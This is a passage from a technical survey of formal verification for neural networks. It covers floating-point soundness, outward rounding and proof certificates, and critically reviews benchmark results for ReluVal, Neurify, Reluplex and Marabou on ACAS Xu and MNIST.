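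A false proof is harder to detect, because there is no input to run. In their comparison of verifiers, Zhou and colleagues list unsound results as one possible reason for missing entries. A result is unsound in this sense if a tool reported a property as proved but the property has a counterexample. They don't say which tools this affected or whether rounding was the cause. Errors in the method itself can also lead to false proofs. An earlier bounding method didn't account for phase variables that the search had already fixed, which could have given incorrect results, so Zhou and colleagues had to extend it before they could use their inequalities.

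### Rounding outward

Floating-point numbers have limited precision, and a tiny rounding error can grow from layer to layer. Wang and colleagues give the example of a neuron with the range [0.00000001, 0.00000002]. If the arithmetic keeps only seven decimal places, both ends round to 0. If the next weight is 1,000, the correct range is [0.00001, 0.00002], but the program computes [0, 0], which contains none of the correct values.

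Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. The first range becomes [0, 0.0000001], and multiplying by 1,000 gives [0, 0.0001], which contains the correct range. The bounds become slightly looser but stay sound. ReluVal and Neurify round outward and use 32-bit numbers, which their developers found precise enough for the properties they tested.

Symbolic bounds need extra care in rounding because raising a coefficient raises the expression only where the input is positive. Suppose a program rounds the upper expression 0.12·x up to 0.2·x. At x = −1, the value falls from −0.12 to −0.2, so the expression may no longer be an upper bound. A safe alternative is to add the largest possible rounding error to the constant term.

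Outward rounding makes the bounds sound for the network evaluated in exact arithmetic. The network that runs on the aircraft also rounds, so its outputs can differ slightly from the exact ones. If the proven margin is smaller than this difference, the property may still fail in use.

### Proof certificates

Later versions of Marabou can produce a proof certificate for an UNSAT result, which a separate program can check without repeating the search. Wu and colleagues describe the certificate as a tree of case splits. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, one for each linear equation. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, and the sum must contradict the variable bounds. A version of Farkas' lemma, a standard theorem about linear programs, guarantees that such multipliers exist whenever the linear constraints have no solution.

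For the query s ≥ 2.5, three branches are enough:

- **Both ReLUs active.** Adding h1 − x1 − x2 = 0, h2 − x1 + x2 = 0 and s − h1 − h2 = 0 gives s − 2·x1 = 0. But s is at least 2.5 and x1 is at most 1, so the left side is at least 0.5.
- **h1 active, h2 inactive.** Adding the equations for h1 and s gives s − h2 − x1 − x2 = 0. With h2 = 0, the left side is again at least 0.5.
- **h1 inactive.** The equation s − h1 − h2 = 0 is enough. With h1 = 0 and h2 ≤ 2, its left side is also at least 0.5.

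The bound h2 ≤ 2 in the last branch comes from the ReLU constraint, not from a linear equation alone, so the certificate has to include it as a lemma with its own proof.

Marabou produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu queries, with little extra running time. The proof trees in these certificates had more than 1.46 million leaves in total. Marabou's own checker confirmed over 99.99% of the leaves, and an established SMT solver confirmed the rest.

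As of 2024, certificates worked with only some of Marabou's features and not with parallel solving, so users had to give up some speed to get them. A formally verified checker that used exact arithmetic was still in development. A certificate covers only the constraints that the solver received, so a correct proof can apply to the wrong problem if the program misread the network file or the user entered the wrong property.

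### Quick tests for bound code

Some simple tests can find many errors in a program that computes bounds, although passing them doesn't prove the program correct.

- **Sample inputs.** Run the network on random points and corners of the box. Every neuron's value must lie inside its numerical range and between its symbolic bounds at that point. The symbolic check catches more errors, such as wrongly keeping x1 + x2 as the upper expression for h1, which leaves the numerical maximum correct.
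- **Shrink the box to one point.** The lower and upper bounds should then both equal the network's output, apart from rounding.
- **Compare with interval propagation.** With ReluVal's rules, the symbolic range must lie inside the interval range. With sloping lower lines it may not, unless the program intersects the two.
- **Bound a smaller box.** Interval propagation never gives a wider range for a smaller box, but methods that choose slopes can. For y = ReLU(x) with x in [−2, 2], DeepPoly uses the lower line y ≥ 0. For x in [−1, 2] it uses y ≥ x, so the lower bound falls from 0 to −1. If the program intersects the new range with the one from the larger box, which is still valid, the final range can't be wider. If it is, the program has an error.
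- **Use a network with known answers.** For the example network, the upper bound on s should be 4 with interval propagation, 3 with the triangle's upper lines, 8/3 after bisecting x1 and 2 after splitting both ReLUs.

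## What the experiments show about tighter bounds

In the example network, a tighter bound on s saves the verifier one split. Only experiments can show how much time tighter bounds save on real networks. Most of the early experiments compare whole tools, though a few change only the bounds. When whole tools are compared, the one with better bounds usually also has a different search or uses more processors, so its lead doesn't come from the bounds alone.

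### Whole tools on ACAS Xu

Wang and colleagues timed ReluVal against Reluplex on 15 ACAS Xu properties, ten of them from the Reluplex paper. They describe a machine with 16 cores and 256 GB of memory, although they mention 8 cores in the abstract. They later ran Neurify on the same properties with 8 cores. The table gives times in seconds, summed over all the networks tested on each property. Reluplex's time limit varied by property, and ">" marks the properties on which it ran out of time.

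| Property | Networks | Reluplex | ReluVal | Neurify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | >443,561 | 14,603 | 459 |
| 2 | 34 | 123,420 | 117,243 | 16,492 |
| 3 | 42 | 35,040 | 19,019 | 601 |
| 4 | 42 | 13,920 | 442 | 55 |
| 5 | 1 | 23,213 | 217 | 21 |
| 6 | 1 | 220,331 | 47 | 1.5 |
| 7 | 1 | >86,400 | 9,240 | 564 |
| 8 | 1 | 43,200 | 40 | 33 |
| 9 | 1 | 116,442 | 15,640 | 921 |
| 10 | 1 | 23,683 | 11 | 1.2 |
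| 11 | 1 | 4,395 | 28 | 0.6 |
| 12 | 1 | 2,556 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 13 | 1 | >172,800 | 148 | 38 |
| 14 | 2 | >172,811 | 289 | 23 |
| 15 | 2 | 31,328 | 877 | 92 |
| Total | | >1,513,100 | 177,844 | 19,301 |

Wang and colleagues report that ReluVal was on average 200 times faster than Reluplex, but they don't say how they averaged. In the table, the speed-up ranges from about 1 on property 2 to over 24,000 on property 12, which ReluVal finished in a tenth of a second. The mean of the 15 speed-ups is about 2,300 and the median is 107, but Reluplex's total time was only 8.5 times ReluVal's. This ratio is low because property 2 took up two-thirds of ReluVal's time, and Reluplex was hardly slower on it. All these figures count a timeout as Reluplex's finishing time, so the true values could be higher.

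Part of ReluVal's speed advantage probably comes from parallel processing. ReluVal checks many boxes at once, while Wang and colleagues describe solvers like Reluplex as hard to parallelize. If Reluplex ran on one core and ReluVal fully used 16, ReluVal used more processor time over the 15 properties than Reluplex did before its timeouts. But running on 16 cores can make ReluVal at most 16 times faster, and on five properties it was more than 1,000 times faster than Reluplex. Those gains must come from the method, which combines symbolic bounds with bisection of the input box and doesn't use simplex.

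The Neurify paper reports an average speed-up of 20 times over ReluVal, but its table gives a mean of about 16, a median of 10, and a ratio of total times of 9. Wang and colleagues reused earlier times for Reluplex and ReluVal instead of measuring them again. If ReluVal had 16 cores and Neurify only 8, the comparison understates Neurify's gain. The tools also differ in more than their bounds, because Neurify replaced bisection with neuron splits and a linear solver.

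Marabou's developers compared its first version with ReluVal and Planet on 180 ACAS Xu queries, with four cores and one hour per query. They ran Marabou in divide-and-conquer mode, where each division produced four parts and gave each part a time limit 1.5 times as long. Marabou was generally faster than Planet but slower than ReluVal. The developers concluded that Marabou needed more network-level reasoning, which they called a key ingredient of ReluVal.

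That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Marabou already had symbolic bounds taken from ReluVal, and the published comparison doesn't include a run without them. Increasing the number of cores to 64 was enough to make Marabou faster than ReluVal on average. At 64 cores, both solved all the ACAS Xu queries within two hours, except for a few on which ReluVal crashed.

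### Switching off one part of a tool

Wang and colleagues ran an ablation on ReluVal's three main techniques, switching off each one and measuring how much worse the rest of the program performed. The table shows how much each technique reduced the bisection depth and running time.

| Technique | Greatest depth | Average depth | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbolic bounds | 42% | 49% | 99.99% |
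| Bisecting the most influential input | 11% | 11% | 96% |
| Monotonicity shortcut | 0.3% | 0.5% | 17% |

A reduction of 99.99% means that ReluVal ran about 10,000 times as fast with symbolic bounds as with interval propagation. Choosing the input made it about 25 times as fast, and the monotonicity shortcut made it about 1.2 times as fast. Halving the depth can save so much time because each level of bisection can double the number of boxes. For example, reducing the average depth from 26 to 13 can cut the number of boxes by a factor of 2^13, or about 8,000.

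The depths in the first row and the running time in the second are best cases, given in the paper as "up to" figures, while the 17% in the third row is an average. The baselines are also unclear. The caption gives interval propagation as the baseline for all three techniques, but the text compares the choice of input with bisecting the inputs in a fixed order.

Even so, the ablation shows that ReluVal depends on symbolic bounds. If interval propagation made it 10,000 times slower on every property, it would be slower than Reluplex on all but property 12. Symbolic bounds might not speed up another verifier as much, because ReluVal can only sample points and cut the box again when its bounds are too loose, whereas Reluplex can repair values, split ReLUs and tighten bounds from single constraints.

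For Neurify, Wang and colleagues measured how much linear relaxation narrows the output ranges. They used 100 MNIST images, let each pixel change by up to 1, 5, 10, 15 or 25, and averaged the widths.

| ReLUs in the network | Interval propagation | Neurify's bounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 111.87 | 52.22 | 53% |
| 100 | 230.27 | 101.72 | 56% |
| 1,024 | 1,271.19 | 624.27 | 51% |

The paper reports these reductions as improvements of 114%, 126% and 104%, because it divides each reduction by the new width instead of the old one. Every width also includes the true range, which no method can reduce, so the overestimate itself shrank by more than half. This test measures the gain over interval propagation, not over ReluVal's symbolic bounds.

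A more useful test put Neurify's linear bounds into ReluVal but kept ReluVal's bisection. On the same three networks, with 100 images and a 600-second limit, this version decided 15% more cases on average than the original ReluVal. Replacing bisection with Neurify's neuron splits then added up to 65% more. So on images, the new splitting method helped more than the new bounds, although Neurify also uses its bounds to choose which neurons to split.

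Neurify's bounds alone often failed on a larger network with 4,804 ReLUs. The table gives the number of timeouts among 100 images.

| Largest change per pixel | Bounds alone | Bounds and neuron splits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 18 | 5 |
| 5 | 58 | 12 |
| 10 | 100 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 80 |
| 25 | 100 | 45 |

For changes of up to 3, the bounds alone settled at least 94 of the 100 images. Among the smaller changes, splitting helped most at 5, where it reduced the timeouts from 58 to 12. At 10, 90 images remained undecided even with splitting. Above 10, the number of timeouts falls, probably because larger changes allow more counterexamples. Wang and colleagues observed this on one of the smaller networks, where counterexamples eventually became common enough to find easily.

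### Giving Reluplex better starting bounds

*Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* contains the cleanest early test of symbolic bounds. The researchers computed bounds for an ACAS Xu network and gave them to Reluplex before it started. Reluplex's search procedure stayed the same, so any systematic difference in time came from the bounds. Their method introduces a new variable for each undecided ReLU, so its bounds are not exactly the same as ReluVal's. Computing them took less than a second per query.

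The 25 queries test whether the network's output stays stable when the inputs change by at most δ, for five starting points and five values of δ. They ran on a computer with an Intel i7 processor and 16 GB of memory. The table groups the queries by verdict and gives total times in seconds.

| Verdict | Queries | Reluplex alone | With symbolic bounds | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNSAT both times | 19 | 31,571 | 4,529 | 7.0 |
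| SAT both times | 5 | 184 | 105 | 1.8 |
| SAT alone, UNSAT with the bounds | 1 | 1,236 | 442 | |

The total time fell from 32,992 seconds to 5,076, a factor of 6.5. The gain was larger for UNSAT queries, as expected, since Reluplex has to rule out every case there but can stop at the first counterexample on a SAT query. On two SAT queries, Reluplex was slightly slower with the bounds, taking 45 seconds instead of 39 and 7 instead of 5.

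The factor of 6.5 depends heavily on a few hard queries. One query took 14,301 seconds without the bounds, 43% of the total, and 2,002 seconds with them. The time for another fell from 6,513 seconds to 141, a factor of 46. A different choice of starting points could have given a quite different overall factor. The paper states a time limit of one hour per run, which evidently didn't apply to these queries.

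The query with two different verdicts is a more serious problem, because at least one of them is wrong. The paper doesn't comment on it, although it warns elsewhere that Reluplex's floating-point arithmetic is unsound. Running the network on the reported counterexample would have shown whether the SAT verdict was correct. Leaving the query out changes the overall speed-up only from 6.5 to 6.9.

Reluplex kept its own constraint-level tightening in both sets of runs, so the experiment measures what symbolic bounds add to that tightening when they are computed once, before the first split. It doesn't show how much more Reluplex would gain from recomputing the bounds after every split, as Marabou does.

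### How many ReLUs the bounds settle

The researchers didn't report how many ReLUs the bounds settled in the ACAS Xu network, but they counted them in eight MNIST networks. For each network they used one image and three values of δ. Only pixels already within δ of full brightness could change, and they could only become brighter, so the input region was smaller than if every pixel could change by δ in either direction. The table covers the two largest networks without convolutional or max-pooling layers.

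| ReLUs | δ | Interval propagation | Symbolic bounds | Planet's bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0.1 | 472 | 1,176 | 1,189 |
| 1,200 | 0.4 | 247 | 790 | 1,089 |
| 1,200 | 0.6 | 181 | 250 | 772 |
| 1,800 | 0.1 | 469 | 1,773 | timeout |
| 1,800 | 0.4 | 271 | 741 | timeout |
| 1,800 | 0.6 | 177 | 263 | timeout |

At δ = 0.1, symbolic bounds left 27 of the 1,800 ReLUs undecided, compared with 1,331 for interval propagation. At δ = 0.6, they left 1,537 undecided, only slightly fewer than the 1,623 for interval propagation.

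Planet's bounds, which come from linear programs, stayed useful at larger values of δ. On the network with 1,200 ReLUs, they settled 772 ReLUs at δ = 0.6, three times as many as the symbolic bounds. But they were much slower to compute. In a robustness test on another image, Planet took 15,823 seconds on this network and the symbolic method took 323. With δ varied in steps of 0.1, both methods proved the network robust up to δ = 0.3 but no further.

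On a network with 600 ReLUs, Planet's extra time did produce a stronger result. Interval propagation took 29 seconds and couldn't prove robustness even at δ = 0.1. Symbolic bounds took 90 seconds and proved it at 0.4, while Planet took 1,297 seconds and proved it at 0.6.

### Better starting bounds in Marabou

Symbolic bounds are now standard in Marabou, and version 2.0 runs DeepPoly by default. The more recent question is whether even tighter bounds are worth the extra time. Shmuel and Katz tested this in Marabou by changing only the bounds computed before the first split. After that split, every version they tested used DeepPoly. They ran 344 robustness queries on MNIST networks, using machines with two cores and 4 GB of memory and a time limit of 14,100 seconds (almost four hours).

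Their method computes joint bounds for two or three selected neurons at a time. They compared it with DeepPoly and with three other ways to compute the starting bounds:

- forward-backward analysis, which solves linear programs but relaxes each neuron separately;
- joint bounds for randomly chosen neurons;
- joint bounds for nearly all neurons.

The table shows how many queries each version solved. A leaky ReLU multiplies negative inputs by a small number instead of replacing them with 0. "8 × 100" means eight hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

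| Network | Queries | DeepPoly | Forward-backward | Selected neurons | Random neurons | Nearly all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 97 | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 33 | 98 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 27 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 9 | 18 | 9 | 0 |
| ReLU, multiplication and softmax | 36 | 10 | 10 | 29 | 10 | 36 |
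| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 18 | 27 | 27 | 18 |
| Total | 344 | 202 | 194 | 301 | 273 | 94 |

Joint bounds for selected neurons raised the total number of queries Marabou solved from 202 with DeepPoly to 301, an increase of 49%. For the first four networks, the paper's text gives 156 solved queries with DeepPoly, but the table's entries add up to 174, and the overall total of 202 is correct only with 174.

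The eight-layer leaky ReLU network alone accounts for 65 of the 99 additional queries solved. The new bounds did not change the number of queries solved on the network with a max function.

The gain came from the joint bounds. Forward-backward analysis, one of the other versions, solved eight fewer queries than DeepPoly, so solving linear programs was not enough by itself. Shmuel and Katz designed their selection rule to find the neurons with the loosest relaxations, but the choice of neurons mattered on only two of the six networks. Randomly chosen neurons worked just as well on the other four.

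The version that computes joint bounds for nearly all neurons probably has the tightest bounds of the five, but it solved the fewest queries. On three networks it solved none within the time limit. On the network with multiplication and softmax, however, it solved all 36 queries, while the selective method solved 29. Tighter bounds therefore help only if the program computes them fast enough to leave time for the search.

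One round of the selective method was almost as effective as ten. It solved 298 queries, compared with 301 for ten rounds, and its average time was 451 seconds, compared with 619. Plain DeepPoly was faster on dozens of easier queries, since Marabou could solve them without tighter bounds.

Shmuel and Katz also report that average solving time fell by 17%, from 751 seconds with DeepPoly to 619 with their method. These averages are hard to compare because each covers only the queries that version solved. On the leaky ReLU network with 14 layers, for example, the average rose from 16 seconds to 1,321 while the number of solved queries rose from 26 to 29. A few hard queries that DeepPoly never solved could account for most of that increase. Comparing times only on queries that both versions solved would avoid this problem.

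### Small networks and few benchmarks

Almost all of these experiments use the same few benchmarks. ReluVal, Neurify, the first Marabou and the test with Reluplex all used ACAS Xu, and most of the other networks classify MNIST digits. The ACAS Xu networks have 300 ReLUs each, and none of the six networks in the 2026 Marabou experiments has more than 800 hidden neurons.

The number of queries can also make a test look broader than it is. In the 2026 experiments, 144 of the 344 queries concern the same image, the first in the MNIST test set, and differ in the network and the allowed change to the pixels. Shmuel and Katz list tests beyond MNIST and comparisons with other multi-neuron methods as future work.

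Wang and colleagues say in their introduction that ReluVal proved 39.4% of 5,000 MNIST images robust. Their results section describes 1,000 images and five limits on the change per pixel, so the 5,000 are probably the same 1,000 images counted five times. The overall percentage doesn't show how quickly the success rate fell as the limit grew. ReluVal proved 956 images robust when each pixel could change by 1 and 721 when it could change by 2. If the 39.4% total is right, that leaves only 293 successes for changes of 3, 4 and 5 combined.

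Neurify was also tested on networks with far more inputs, malware detectors that take 545,334 features of an Android app. The property is that adding permissions to a malicious app doesn't make the network classify it as harmless. With a one-hour limit and 500 queries per network, the number of timeouts rose from 21 on a network with 100 ReLUs to 41 with 210 and 176 with 400. Neurify therefore decided most queries despite the large number of inputs, but more ReLUs made them harder. The counts of proofs and counterexamples are less reliable, because one table in the paper lists 1,192 properties as safe and 70 as violated across the three networks, while another reverses these numbers.

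The largest network in Neurify's tests steers a car and has 10,276 ReLUs. Wang and colleagues tested on ten images whether its steering angle stays within 30 degrees of the original when an image's pixels change slightly. When each pixel could change by 1, Neurify proved the property for five images and timed out on the other five. At 2, it proved the property for one image, found counterexamples for two and timed out on seven. At 5, it proved the property for none and found counterexamples for seven.
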